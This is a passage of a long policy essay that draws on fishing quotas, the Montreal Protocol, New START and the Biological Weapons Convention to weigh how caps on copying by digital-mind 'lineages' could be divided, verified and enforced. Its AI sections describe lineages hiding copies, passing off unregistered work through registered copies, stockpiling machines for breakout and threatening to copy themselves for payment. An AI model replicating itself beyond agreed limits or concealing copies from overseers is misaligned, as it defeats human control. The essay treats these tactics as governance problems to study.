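| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 52% | 1,057 | 4.2 |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 34% | 898 | 3.2 |
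| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 32% | 755 (forecast) | 2.7 (forecast) |

From 2019 to 2024 the fleets caught less each year than their governments allowed. The excess was already in the published quotas before fishing began, so better surveillance would not have removed it.

ICES also compares official catch reports with its own estimates. In 2005, when the older fishing states still agreed on a total, the two differed by 66,022 tonnes, or 12% of the catch. In 2014, during the dispute, the difference was under 1%, and since 2019 the ICES tables have shown none. Reporting has improved for several reasons, but one may be that skippers have less reason to hide catches when their government sets its own quota.

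The dispute over shares caused only part of the decline. ICES's revised estimates put fishing pressure from 2009 until 2021 below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch. The number of young fish also collapsed, from about 27 billion two-year-olds joining the stock in 2012 to under 3 billion in 2023. Scientists also raised their advised catch by two-thirds between 2018 and 2020, while the stock, by their current estimates, fell by about a quarter. Because of the dispute, nobody could cut the total catch quickly once the young fish failed to appear. By 2024, fishing pressure was about 40% above the sustainable level.

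### The deal of December 2025

ICES advised catching no more than 174,357 tonnes in 2026, 70% less than in its previous advice. The spawning stock had fallen below 3.07 million tonnes, and ICES thinks the fish may fail to replace themselves below that level.

IceNews' *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK* (2024) reported a sharing agreement between Norway, the Faroe Islands and the UK, and Iceland joined them in a new one in December 2025. The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) sets the total catch for 2026 at 299,010 tonnes and gives the UK 30.55% of it, Norway 26.4%, the Faroe Islands 12% and Iceland 10.5%. The UK's share was 25.36% before the other three each transferred between 1.35 and 2 percentage points to it, apparently largely in exchange for access to British waters.

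The total the four chose was 71% above the headline advice, but it was one of the alternatives ICES had calculated. It came from a rule that lowers fishing pressure in proportion to the shortage of spawning fish. ICES estimated a 57% chance that this total would leave the stock below the danger level in 2027, compared with 50% under its own recommendation and 39% with no fishing. Governments can therefore accept the same science and still choose different totals.

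The four shares add up to 79.45%, or about 237,600 tonnes, which leaves 61,400 for the EU, Greenland and Russia. But Russia alone set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes, which brought the five parties' claims to 102% of the total, not counting the EU or Greenland. Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, expected the 2026 catch to reach about 400,000 tonnes (*Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027*, 2026). That is about a third more than the total the four parties had set and 2.3 times what ICES had advised.

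This can happen even when every country's claim is reasonable. Suppose three countries share a stock. Based on past catches, their shares would be 60%, 30% and 10%. Based on where the fish now live, they would be 35%, 30% and 35%. The shares add up to 100% either way, but if each country uses the principle that suits it best, they claim 60%, 30% and 35%, or 125% in total. If the agreed total is 100,000 tonnes, they will catch 125,000, even though they report every fish.

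The result is general. Let s(i, k) be the share of party i under principle k, where the shares under each principle add up to 1. Then

sum over i of [the largest s(i, k) for party i] ≥ 1

and the two sides are equal only if every principle gives every party exactly the same share. Whenever two principles disagree at all, the best claims add up to more than there is. Adding a third principle, such as how much a country's economy depends on fishing, can only raise the sum or leave it where it was.

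The other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which manages fishing in the region's international waters, have since limited Russia to 1,495 tonnes of mackerel in those waters, according to a European Commission release republished as Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). They also forbid their own vessels to refuel Russian ships that exceed the limit or to take fish from them at sea, and the EU, the UK and Iceland close their ports to ships carrying the excess. According to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026), the measures came into force on August 28, and the EU had already turned ships away that summer.

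These penalties fall mainly on the offender, so they do less harm to the countries imposing them than overfishing in return would. They also resemble the closed ports of 1911. But the fur seal bargain also included shares that the parties would accept, and nobody has offered Russia such a share. The Commission blames the state of the stock on years of overfishing, "particularly by the Russian Federation", but Russia took 9% of the catch in 2024, while Norway took 28% and the UK 25%.

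Even so, the partial deal seems to have helped. The expected catch for 2026 is close to half that of 2025, and ICES now puts the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes, just above the danger level. The Norwegian institute's mackerel scientist, Are Salthaug, credits this partly to the lower catches and partly to a decent number of two-year-olds. ICES has advised a maximum of 352,938 tonnes for 2027. The fishing industry welcomed this as a doubling of the previous advice (it is 102% higher), while *Maquereau* (Lecourrier.vn, 2026) reported it as an 11% cut in catches. Both are correct, because the fleets had caught so much more than ICES advised. In *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026), Ian Gatt, who speaks for the Scottish mackerel industry, said that the recovery vindicated the four parties' total, but that a sharing agreement among all the coastal states remained essential.

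Atlantic yellowfin tuna show the same pattern. *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* (Bylett, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the governments that manage the fishery again failed to agree on shares, after catches had exceeded the limit for twelve straight years. By contrast, *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in October on their 2027 Barents Sea quotas, during a dispute over access to ports and fishing grounds. They get on no better than the mackerel states do, but there are only two of them, they have divided the cod roughly equally since the 1970s, and this year they had a larger catch to divide.

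### Fleets that hide

Elsewhere, the difficulty is detecting the boats. Many large ships carry a transmitter that broadcasts their identity and position, and anyone can follow the signals. Satellite radar can detect a metal hull whether or not the ship is broadcasting. In *Nature* in 2024, Fernando Paolo and colleagues compared the broadcast signals with radar images of coastal waters taken between 2017 and 2021. They estimated that 72% to 76% of the world's industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking, many of them around Africa and South and Southeast Asia.

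A ship missing from public tracking may be operating legally, since some countries do not require the transmitters and some follow their fleets through private systems. Radar images also show a ship's position and approximate size, but not its owner or what is in its hold. Still, more surveillance could make the most difference in these waters. It would matter less in the mackerel fishery. The UK will require remote electronic monitoring on mackerel boats and similar vessels in its waters from 2027, which may well improve the catch records, but monitoring cannot settle how Iceland and the EU should split the stock.

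### Dividing a copying cap

Lineages negotiating a copying cap would face the mackerel problem of dividing shares before the problem of hidden copies. For example, three lineages might negotiate a cap of 1,000 copies. Ada's lineage already runs 700 copies and owns 40% of the compute, Ben's runs 250 and owns 50%, and Cy's runs 50 and owns 10%. Ada wants shares based on existing numbers, which would give her 700. Ben wants them based on compute, which would give him 500. Cy wants equal shares, or 333 each. Their claims total 1,533 copies, so if each lineage runs what it considers its fair share, they exceed the cap by more than half without hiding any copies.

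Fishing states can argue about the history behind their quotas but cannot easily change it, while lineages can change their numbers by copying. If negotiators base shares on existing numbers, every lineage has a reason to copy as fast as possible before the talks end. The negotiators could use the numbers from an earlier date, before anyone expected a cap, but this would favour whoever had copied most by then. Dividing by compute encourages parties to stockpile machines, which a cheat would also do to prepare for breakout. Giving each lineage an equal share rewards splitting. Iceland cannot split into five states to collect five quotas, but Cy's lineage could declare itself five lineages overnight, each with much the same claim to be a separate party.

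New copies within a lineage are the easier case. If each new copy brought its own entitlement, there would be no cap, so the share has to belong to the lineage, and new copies must live within it. This may seem harsh to a copy that falls out with its lineage and wants to leave. It remembers agreeing to the cap as clearly as the others do, and it could reasonably ask to take part of the share with it. A rule that allowed this by dividing the old share, instead of adding a new one, would keep the total fixed and remove the reward for splitting.

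A newly trained mind with no place in any existing lineage is more like Iceland in 2006. It has no history of copying, it may soon be able to copy on a large scale, and it has no reason to comply with an agreement that gives it nothing. The parties could set aside a reserve for newcomers, as three mackerel parties did in 2014, but that reserve was too small. The right size would be even harder to guess for digital minds, since developers release new models every few months, whereas the mackerel fishery gained only two large newcomers, Iceland and Greenland, in about ten years. Alternatively, newcomers could buy shares from existing holders, much as fishing companies trade quotas in some national fisheries. The total would then stay the same however many arrived, although a poor newcomer might never be able to afford a share.

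Agents would also have less time than the mackerel states, which argued for fifteen years while the stock supported catches well above scientific advice. If a rejected lineage responded by doubling every month, the others might have less than a year to settle with it or stop it.

The 1911 treaty is a better model than the mackerel quotas for at least part of the problem. It confined the seal harvest to a few places and outlawed it everywhere else, instead of requiring a count of every seal that every ship killed. Lineages could similarly agree to run copies only at declared sites, so that a copy anywhere else would be a breach however many copies there were in total. Hidden copies would be harder to catch than sealing ships, though, because a ship had to go where the seals were and then bring the skins to market, while a copy can work in any building with enough electricity and deliver its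 work over a network.

Compensation could also carry over to limits on copying. In the earlier example of ten lineages, each earned 100 a month under the cap and 60 if everyone broke it. Suppose one of them copies so cheaply that it would earn 130 without a cap. It will refuse to join for 100, but if the other nine each pay it 4 a month, it earns 136 inside the agreement and they each keep 96, still far more than 60. As with the seals, the money comes out of what restraint saves, so the lineages can trust the offer only as much as they trust the cap to hold.

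Such payments might encourage others to make threats in order to be paid. Canada and Japan were paid because their fleets could wipe out the seals, and another country seeking payment would have had to build ships and train crews. A lineage might need only a warehouse of idle machines and a plausible threat to copy itself onto them. The parties could limit this by paying only for capacity that existed before the talks, but they would then have to deal with newcomers who had real capacity and received no payment.

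The form of payment also matters. Sealskins can't be used to hunt more seals, but a lineage that receives compute for limiting its copying can use it to run more copies, and money can buy compute. The safest payment would probably be a share of the other lineages' earnings, paid monthly in arrears and forfeited if an undeclared copy is discovered. The lineage most tempted to copy itself would then risk losing a regular income, which would matter to it only as long as it expected to need one.

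## Emissions: the Montreal Protocol and the unreported CFC-11

Barrett's models suggest that countries can hold one another to a demanding agreement only in small groups. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, looks like a counterexample. Every country belongs to it and no higher authority enforces it, yet its members have stopped nearly all production of the chemicals it first covered. When somebody secretly resumed making one of them, CFC-11, scientists noticed the change in the air.

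Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, non-toxic and hard to burn, and manufacturers used them for decades in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They are so stable that they drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the danger in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. According to the WTO, every country had ratified it by 2009.

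### Schedules, money and a trade ban

The original Montreal Protocol required members to halve their production and use of five CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. Members later agreed to a complete phase-out, by the end of 1995 in richer countries and by 2010 in developing ones, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). A decision to speed up a phase-out binds every member six months later, without further ratification.

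Because the Protocol measured cuts from past levels, countries could secure a higher baseline by producing more before the talks. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, found evidence that countries did this, which increased total world production. Lineages might likewise rush to copy themselves before talks on a cap.

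Poorer countries objected to equal treatment. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that India and China blamed countries with less than a quarter of the world's people for over 90% of its CFCs. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person were therefore given ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members also agreed to set up a fund to cover these countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Richer members had contributed over $2.5 billion to it by 2009.

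To deal with countries that stayed out, the members restricted trade. UNEP's *Article 4*, the relevant clause of the treaty, gave each member a year to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. The original text also barred developing members from exporting to non-members from 1993. For richer members, it discouraged such exports through the way it measured consumption:

consumption = production + imports − exports

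A country that made 100 tonnes and exported 30 normally counted as consuming 70. From 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so if the 30 tonnes went to them, it counted as consuming all 100. A later amendment banned exports to non-members.

A country with no CFC factories had little to gain by staying out of the Protocol, because it would lose its foreign suppliers. If it joined, it could keep buying for years, since richer members could produce up to 15% above their own limits to supply developing countries.

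The fund and the ban reinforced each other. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country c, after counting what it gains from its own restraint. The fund pays it p, and losing all its foreign trade in these goods would cost it L. If members account for a fraction m of that trade, the country does better by joining when

m × L > c − p, or m > (c − p)/L

With c = 30, L = 50 and no fund, a country joins only if members already account for more than 60% of its trade. If the fund pays it 20, the threshold falls to 20%. Each country that joins raises m for those still outside, so membership can spread quickly once it passes the threshold.

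Members could exempt a non-member from the ban if it showed that it was keeping to the limits. In the amended text, which UNEP also publishes, a country that has accepted the limits on some chemicals but not others counts as a non-member only for the others.

### How much the treaty asked for

In his study for FAO, Barrett reconciled the Protocol with his theory by arguing that it had required little sacrifice. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the treaty with the same cuts made by the United States alone. Sunstein reproduces its estimates, with money in billions of 1985 dollars.

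| | No controls | United States acts alone | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Cost to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Loss of ozone by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Loss of ozone by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent on cutting CFCs even if it had acted alone, so it had no reason to cheat. It had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Barrett concluded that the Protocol might not have achieved much more than countries would have done anyway.

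The ozone figures make Barrett's reading hard to accept for the world as a whole. American cuts alone would have made almost no difference to ozone by 2100, because other countries' use was growing. The treaty was worth a further $2.2 trillion to the United States, nearly all of which depended on what other countries did. Barrett's reading therefore holds only if most other countries were also ready to cut on their own, but European governments wanted only a freeze in 1987. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* projected production from its relationship to national income between 1976 and 1988, and found that it would have tripled over fifty years without the Protocol. That estimate may be too high, since the ozone hole and cheaper substitutes might have led some countries to cut without a treaty.

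The fund is further evidence that some members did face a sacrifice, although a country can hold out for money to do what it would have done anyway. The trade ban is harder to judge because members never had to impose it, which could mean either that the threat worked perfectly or that nobody needed threatening. Barrett himself later gave the threat much of the credit, in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009). Members feared that CFC production would move to countries outside the treaty, so they would have gained by carrying out the threat.

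The treaty was probably cheap for the rich countries that pushed for it, while the fund and the trade ban brought in countries for which it was not. If so, the Protocol is an exception to Barrett's rule about large groups mainly because its members had a better way to punish than dropping their own limits.

### The unreported CFC-11

By 2010 every country was bound to have stopped making CFC-11, most of which had gone into insulating foam. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to continue but decline. They can estimate the world's emissions without visiting a factory, by measuring the air at remote stations and working out a balance:

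emissions = amount destroyed in a year − fall in the total amount

Suppose the atmosphere destroys 100,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in a year. If the amount in the air falls by 46,000 tonnes, someone must have emitted 54,000. If it falls by only 33,000, emissions must have been 67,000.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) estimated in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 from 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000, give or take 5,000. Yet countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006.

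The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew by half, which is consistent with rising emissions in the north. Montzka and colleagues calculated that changes in stratospheric circulation might explain up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. But when they held emissions constant in their simulations, the difference did not grow. Old foam was also an unlikely source, because it would have had to leak at twice the rate of fifteen years earlier. The remaining explanation was new, unreported production.

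The first clue to its location came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. Two other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts had risen and fallen together there every autumn since 2009, and after 2012 CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them.

In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) narrowed the search for the source using stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where CFC-11 concentrations jumped whenever polluted air passed over. They combined the measurements with weather data to simulate where that air had come from. The source was mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei (Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*). Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, which accounted for 40% to 60% of the global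 increase. Nobody has located the rest. Many parts of the world have no station close enough to detect such emissions, and the treaty's members have since begun to expand the network (University of Bristol, 2021).

The excess emissions began in 2012 or 2013. Montzka discussed the slower decline in atmospheric CFC-11 at conferences in 2016, when it was still unclear whether emissions or air movements were responsible. The paper appeared in May 2018. Public discovery therefore took five to six years, and tracing the source to eastern China took another year.

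The response was much quicker. Campaigners and journalists found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11, and China began inspections in late 2018. Its officials reported arrests, seizures and demolished plants, according to idw, a German science news service, but they found far less of the gas than the atmospheric data implied. Even so, *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) estimated that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about the level of 2008–2012. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of the decline, with a wide margin of error. The inspections may not explain all of it. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, had fallen in the region a year or two earlier, so some production may have stopped before the discovery became public.

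Air measurements also understated the unreported production, because most of the new CFC-11 was probably still inside foam. Montzka and colleagues estimate it at between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. The foam will keep leaking for decades, though they expect the damage to the ozone layer to be small if production does not resume.

The other members never had to punish China, whose government closed factories that were breaking its own laws. The case is therefore good evidence that independent parties can detect a breach and embarrass a government into acting, but much weaker evidence that they could have forced a government that wanted to protect its factories to close them.

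### Kyoto, where leaving was cheap

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, had no trade ban. It required modest cuts from most industrial countries between 2008 and 2012, and none from developing countries. The United States signed but never ratified it. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2006 they were 28% above that target, and in 2011 it announced it was leaving. A country that missed its target was supposed to make deeper cuts in the next period, but it could avoid this by refusing a target for that period. Policy Exchange points out that making the penalty binding would also have required an amendment, which any country could decline to ratify.

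Igor Shishlov and colleagues reviewed the final figures in the journal *Climate Policy* in 2016 and found that all 36 countries that took part fully had complied. Nine had emitted more than their limits and covered the difference with credits, mostly bought from abroad. The group as a whole beat its target comfortably, largely because industry in the former communist countries had collapsed before the treaty existed. Compliance was perfect partly because Canada had left and many of the remaining targets were easy. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, which the United States has left twice, countries choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them.

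A trade ban would have been harder to apply to greenhouse gases. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they can't tell from a sheet of aluminium how much its production emitted, which depends partly on where the smelter got its electricity. The Montreal negotiators had the same problem with goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. They had planned to consider banning these goods, but dropped the idea after experts advised that a ban was unworkable.

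### Refusing to trade with unregistered minds

CFC-11 from a factory in Shandong mixes into the world's air, where anyone with the right instrument can measure it without China's permission. The only traces of a hidden copy of a digital mind are its heat, its power use and its dealings with others. Permitted computers also produce heat and use power, and neither spreads around the world in a form that a station in Hawaii could sample.

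The delay in detection would also matter more for digital minds than it did for CFC-11. If catching a cheat took five and a half years on average, the chance of detection would be about 1.5% a month, slightly above the 1.3% needed to deter steady cheating in the example of ten lineages. But a lineage that doubled its hidden copies every month could reach breakout in ten months. Stored copies would also be a more serious leftover than old foam, which cannot make more CFC-11, because a single copy can start a lineage again.

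If hidden copies are hard to find, the parties might make them useless by refusing to trade with any mind that is not on an agreed register. In the same example, a lineage that breaks the cap alone earns 150 a month instead of 100. If it sells equal amounts of work to each of the other nine, each customer brings in about 17 a month. It would then lose about 67 if four of them refused to buy, which is more than the 50 it gained by cheating. But if the remaining five resell its work to those four for a small fee, the refusals cost it very little.

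Such resale would be hard to stop, because a digital mind's work is like the goods that the Montreal negotiators gave up trying to ban. A legal brief or a program carries no sign of whether a registered copy wrote it. A lineage with 100 registered copies could sell the work of 300 under the names of the registered ones. Customers might wonder how 100 copies produced so much, but the lineage could truthfully say that minds can run faster or use better software.

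The incentives are also less favourable than they were for CFCs. Chemical companies such as DuPont expected to profit from substitutes, so they wanted broad membership to keep outsiders from undercutting them. Registered lineages would also want cheaper competitors excluded, but customers would have to refuse to hire those competitors, and so give up cheap labour. Each customer could leave the refusing to others, so free riding is again a problem.

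Cutting off a hidden lineage's supplies looks more promising than refusing to buy its work. The lineage may be able to disguise its work, but it still needs chips and electricity, much as a country without CFC factories needed foreign suppliers. If the few companies that make advanced chips sold only to registered buyers, hidden copies would be harder to multiply. This would do little about a lineage that had stockpiled machines before the cap began, or one with enough savings to last until breakout.

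The exemption for non-members that keep to the limits would be worth adopting. A newly trained mind could then trade without joining the agreement, provided it let the members check how many copies it was running. Stolen copies would need separate treatment, because a ban aimed at the thief would also shut the copies out of honest work and leave them dependent on him for power. If the parties instead promised to register any stolen copy that reported itself, and to find it a machine to run on, the thief would have to worry that any copy he started might report itself.

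## Arms control: counted missiles and hidden biological weapons

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two kinds of arms agreement. One began a series of limits on their long-range missiles, whose launch sites satellites could photograph and count. The other, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), banned germ weapons in every country that joined but did not provide for inspectors. The two powers mostly kept to the missile limits, but the Soviet Union greatly expanded its germ weapons programme soon after signing the ban.

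### What the missile treaties counted

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) traces the missile treaties from the SALT I agreement of 1972 to New START, which expired in February 2026. SALT I limited launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, because satellites could see them and the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors. It did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, so both countries fitted several to each. Their warhead totals rose steeply while their launchers stayed within the limits. Similarly, a lineage of digital minds under a headcount limit could run its permitted copies faster. The INF Treaty of 1987 introduced inspectors and abolished ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. START I, in 1991, also provided for inspectors and cut the long-range arsenals.

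New START took effect in February 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The two sides counted the warheads actually mounted on missiles, but counted each deployed bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. As the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* (2021) points out, bombers normally carry no warheads, so this rule slightly inflated the official totals.

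The treaty did not count warheads in storage. In March 2021 the United States declared 1,357 deployed warheads, out of a stockpile that the Federation put at 3,800. But a stored warhead is little use without a launcher, and the treaty limited launchers, including empty ones. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the limit of 800 was meant to hinder breakout by keeping either side from holding a large reserve of launchers and bombers.

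### Following one missile

A mobile missile travels on a truck and is harder to watch than one in a silo. Under New START, Russia had to notify the United States 48 hours before a new mobile missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could look for it, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* describes. Each missile carried a unique serial number, which also appeared in the data the two countries exchanged. A missile in storage had to stay at a declared facility away from the launch bases. Russia had to report when a missile moved or changed status, and twice a year it sent a full inventory, including the number of warheads at each missile base.

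Russia could have lied in any of these reports, so inspectors checked samples. A U.S. State Department fact sheet (2010) describes two types of inspection. Each country could make up to ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons and up to eight to sites with weapons out of service. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, they received a list of how many warheads each missile carried. They chose one missile, and the hosts opened it so the inspectors could count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design but not their number. Anyone who falsified the list had to do so before knowing which missile the inspectors would pick.

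Suppose an inspector found missile 4471 at a base in Siberia when the latest data placed it in a depot near Moscow. Either Russia had failed to report a move or two missiles had the same number, and both would violate the treaty. A missile without a number would also be a violation, even if Russia was well below its limits.

Opening one missile per visit sounds like a weak check, but its strength depends on how much a country cheats. If a fraction f of the missiles carry more warheads than the list states, and the inspectors choose at random, their chance of finding at least one in n visits is

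1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a country deploys 500 missiles and secretly adds a warhead to ten of them. Inspectors who check ten missiles a year have an 18% chance of finding at least one of the altered missiles that year. The chance rises to 65% if the country adds a warhead to 50 missiles, and to over 99% if it adds one to 200.

Inspectors visited only declared sites, so the two countries had to use satellites to look for undeclared ones. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) describes inspections as a way to confirm the exchanged data, with satellites and other monitoring supplementing both. In 2011 each side made all 18 inspections it was allowed. The countries carried out 328 inspections in total before the pandemic halted them in 2020, and they never resumed. By 2021 the countries had also exchanged 21,727 notifications.

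### Breaches and the end of New START

Earlier accusations show that a violation is easier to prove when it can be photographed. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet Union insisted that the radar was for tracking spacecraft, but admitted the violation in 1989 and later demolished it. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile with a range prohibited by the INF Treaty. A photograph cannot show a missile's range, and Russia was still denying the charge when the treaty ended in 2019.

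Russia's main breaches of New START were open. It refused an American inspection in August 2022, according to the U.S. State Department (2023). In January 2023, the United States formally found Russia in violation for the first time, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In February, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending inventories and notifications, and the United States began withholding its own.

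The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) adds two more breaches by Russia, which refused to attend meetings of the treaty's commission and to discuss exchanging data from missile tests. The department had high confidence that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the limit of 1,550 warheads by a small number for part of the year. It did not consider this a threat to national security.

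Russia also complained, saying it could not confirm that changes the United States had made to meet the limits were permanent. The United States had converted some bombers and submarine tubes so that they could no longer launch nuclear weapons. Russia's worry had some basis. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the United States could reopen four tubes on each submarine, and that Congress provided $62 million in 2025 for this work to begin after March 1, 2026.

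Withholding data in return did the United States little harm, but it did not persuade Russia to return, since Russia's grievance was about Ukraine. Even so, both countries seem to have stayed roughly within the limits for three years after Russia suspended the checks. Both militaries had planned their forces around those limits, and satellites would probably have revealed a large build-up.

New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to observe the treaty's limits informally for another year, but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). Donald Trump wanted a new treaty, and American officials wanted it to include China and cover Russia's shorter-range weapons. Russia then said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met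 in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) confirms that negotiations had not begun by December.

The Federation estimates that if both countries loaded every available warhead, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. Bombers could take on weapons within days or weeks, but submarines would take many months because they would have to return to port in turn.

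China has been the main obstacle to a wider agreement. It has just over 600 warheads and may have 1,000 by 2030, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*. It refuses to negotiate until the United States and Russia cut their larger arsenals. A common limit of 1,550 would let China more than double its arsenal, and a freeze would keep its arsenal smaller than theirs.

Agreeing on limits can also be harder for three rivals than for two. Two rivals can both be satisfied with equal numbers, but some American strategists now want forces large enough to deter Russia and China together. If each of three countries insisted on having at least as many warheads as the other two combined, all three demands could be met only if none of them had any warheads, because the total would have to be at least twice itself. Lineages that feared alliances against them could make the same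 incompatible demands.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975 and now has nearly 190 members. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It sets no numerical limits, so a tank of bacteria can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto any action there.

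The United States had already renounced germ weapons in 1969, after deciding that it could do without them. But in about 1973 the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, which made real vaccines and medicines while secretly developing germ weapons. According to former officials, the whole Soviet programme, including military laboratories and other ministries, employed about 60,000 people at its height.

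At Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, Biopreparat built a plant with ten 20,000-litre fermenters to make 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production. It did not run at that scale in peacetime. The plan was to keep seed cultures and idle production lines ready, and to start production when war threatened. An inspector looking only for finished weapons could have missed most of the programme.

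In April 1979 people began dying of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a nearby military laboratory but could not prove it, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier found the official explanation plausible, took a team to the city in 1992. They asked survivors and relatives where each victim had been during the day.

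Meselson and colleagues reported in *Science* in 1994 that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, and that animals had died in villages farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown that way on April 2, shortly before the first people fell ill. At least 66 people died, and the team calculated that the laboratory might have released less than a gram of spores.

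The outbreak exposed only one laboratory. Western governments learned the size of the programme mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991. Their hosts had cleaned up and had a peaceful explanation for everything, but the visitors left convinced that the work was offensive. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's second-in-command, defected to the United States in 1992 and described the organization in detail. That year Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted that the programme had existed and that the military had caused the deaths.

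Russia then agreed to let British and American teams visit its sites, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, before the teams could see the main military laboratories. The US government still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

The lack of inspections also made it harder for a country to prove it was complying. Alibek later wrote that he had believed the United States was secretly making germ weapons too, until he toured its former facilities in December 1991 and found no such work.

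### Why nobody can count germ weapons

In the late 1990s the US Defense Department tested how easily someone could build a small germ factory unnoticed. Its team bought ordinary commercial equipment, set it up in the Nevada desert and produced harmless bacteria similar to anthrax. No satellite could have distinguished the building from a workshop. The project cost about $1.6 million, and the *New York Times* revealed it in September 2001.

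Larger plants are easier to find, but their purpose is no easier to determine, because the same fermenters can make vaccines, medicines, pesticides or weapons. Biopreparat had legitimate products to show visitors.

Destroying a stock of biological weapons does little good if anyone keeps a seed culture. Suppose a vial contains a billion bacteria and a 20,000-litre tank could hold 20 million times as many. Filling the tank from the vial would take about 25 doublings, or roughly a day at one doubling an hour. In practice it takes longer, because technicians move the culture through several progressively larger vessels. The size of the seed hardly matters, because a vial with a thousandth as many bacteria would need only ten more hours. How much anthrax a country can make depends mainly on its tanks, nutrients and drying equipment.

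UN inspectors in Iraq used this after the 1991 Gulf War. They had the right to go almost anywhere, yet Iraq concealed its biological weapons for four years. The inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the food for bacterial cultures. This was many times what its hospitals could use. Iraq could not explain where much of it had gone, and in July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents. It admitted loading them into bombs and missiles only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August.

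| | Long-range missiles | Germ weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the object | Up to about 200 tonnes, plus a silo, submarine or large truck | A vial of seed culture, and equipment that fits in an ordinary building |
| Peaceful uses | Few, apart from launching satellites | Vaccines, medicines, brewing and pesticides |
| Time to rebuild after destruction | Years | Days or weeks, if the equipment survives |
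| One undetected breach | A few warheads added to about 1,550 | Possibly enough to attack a city |

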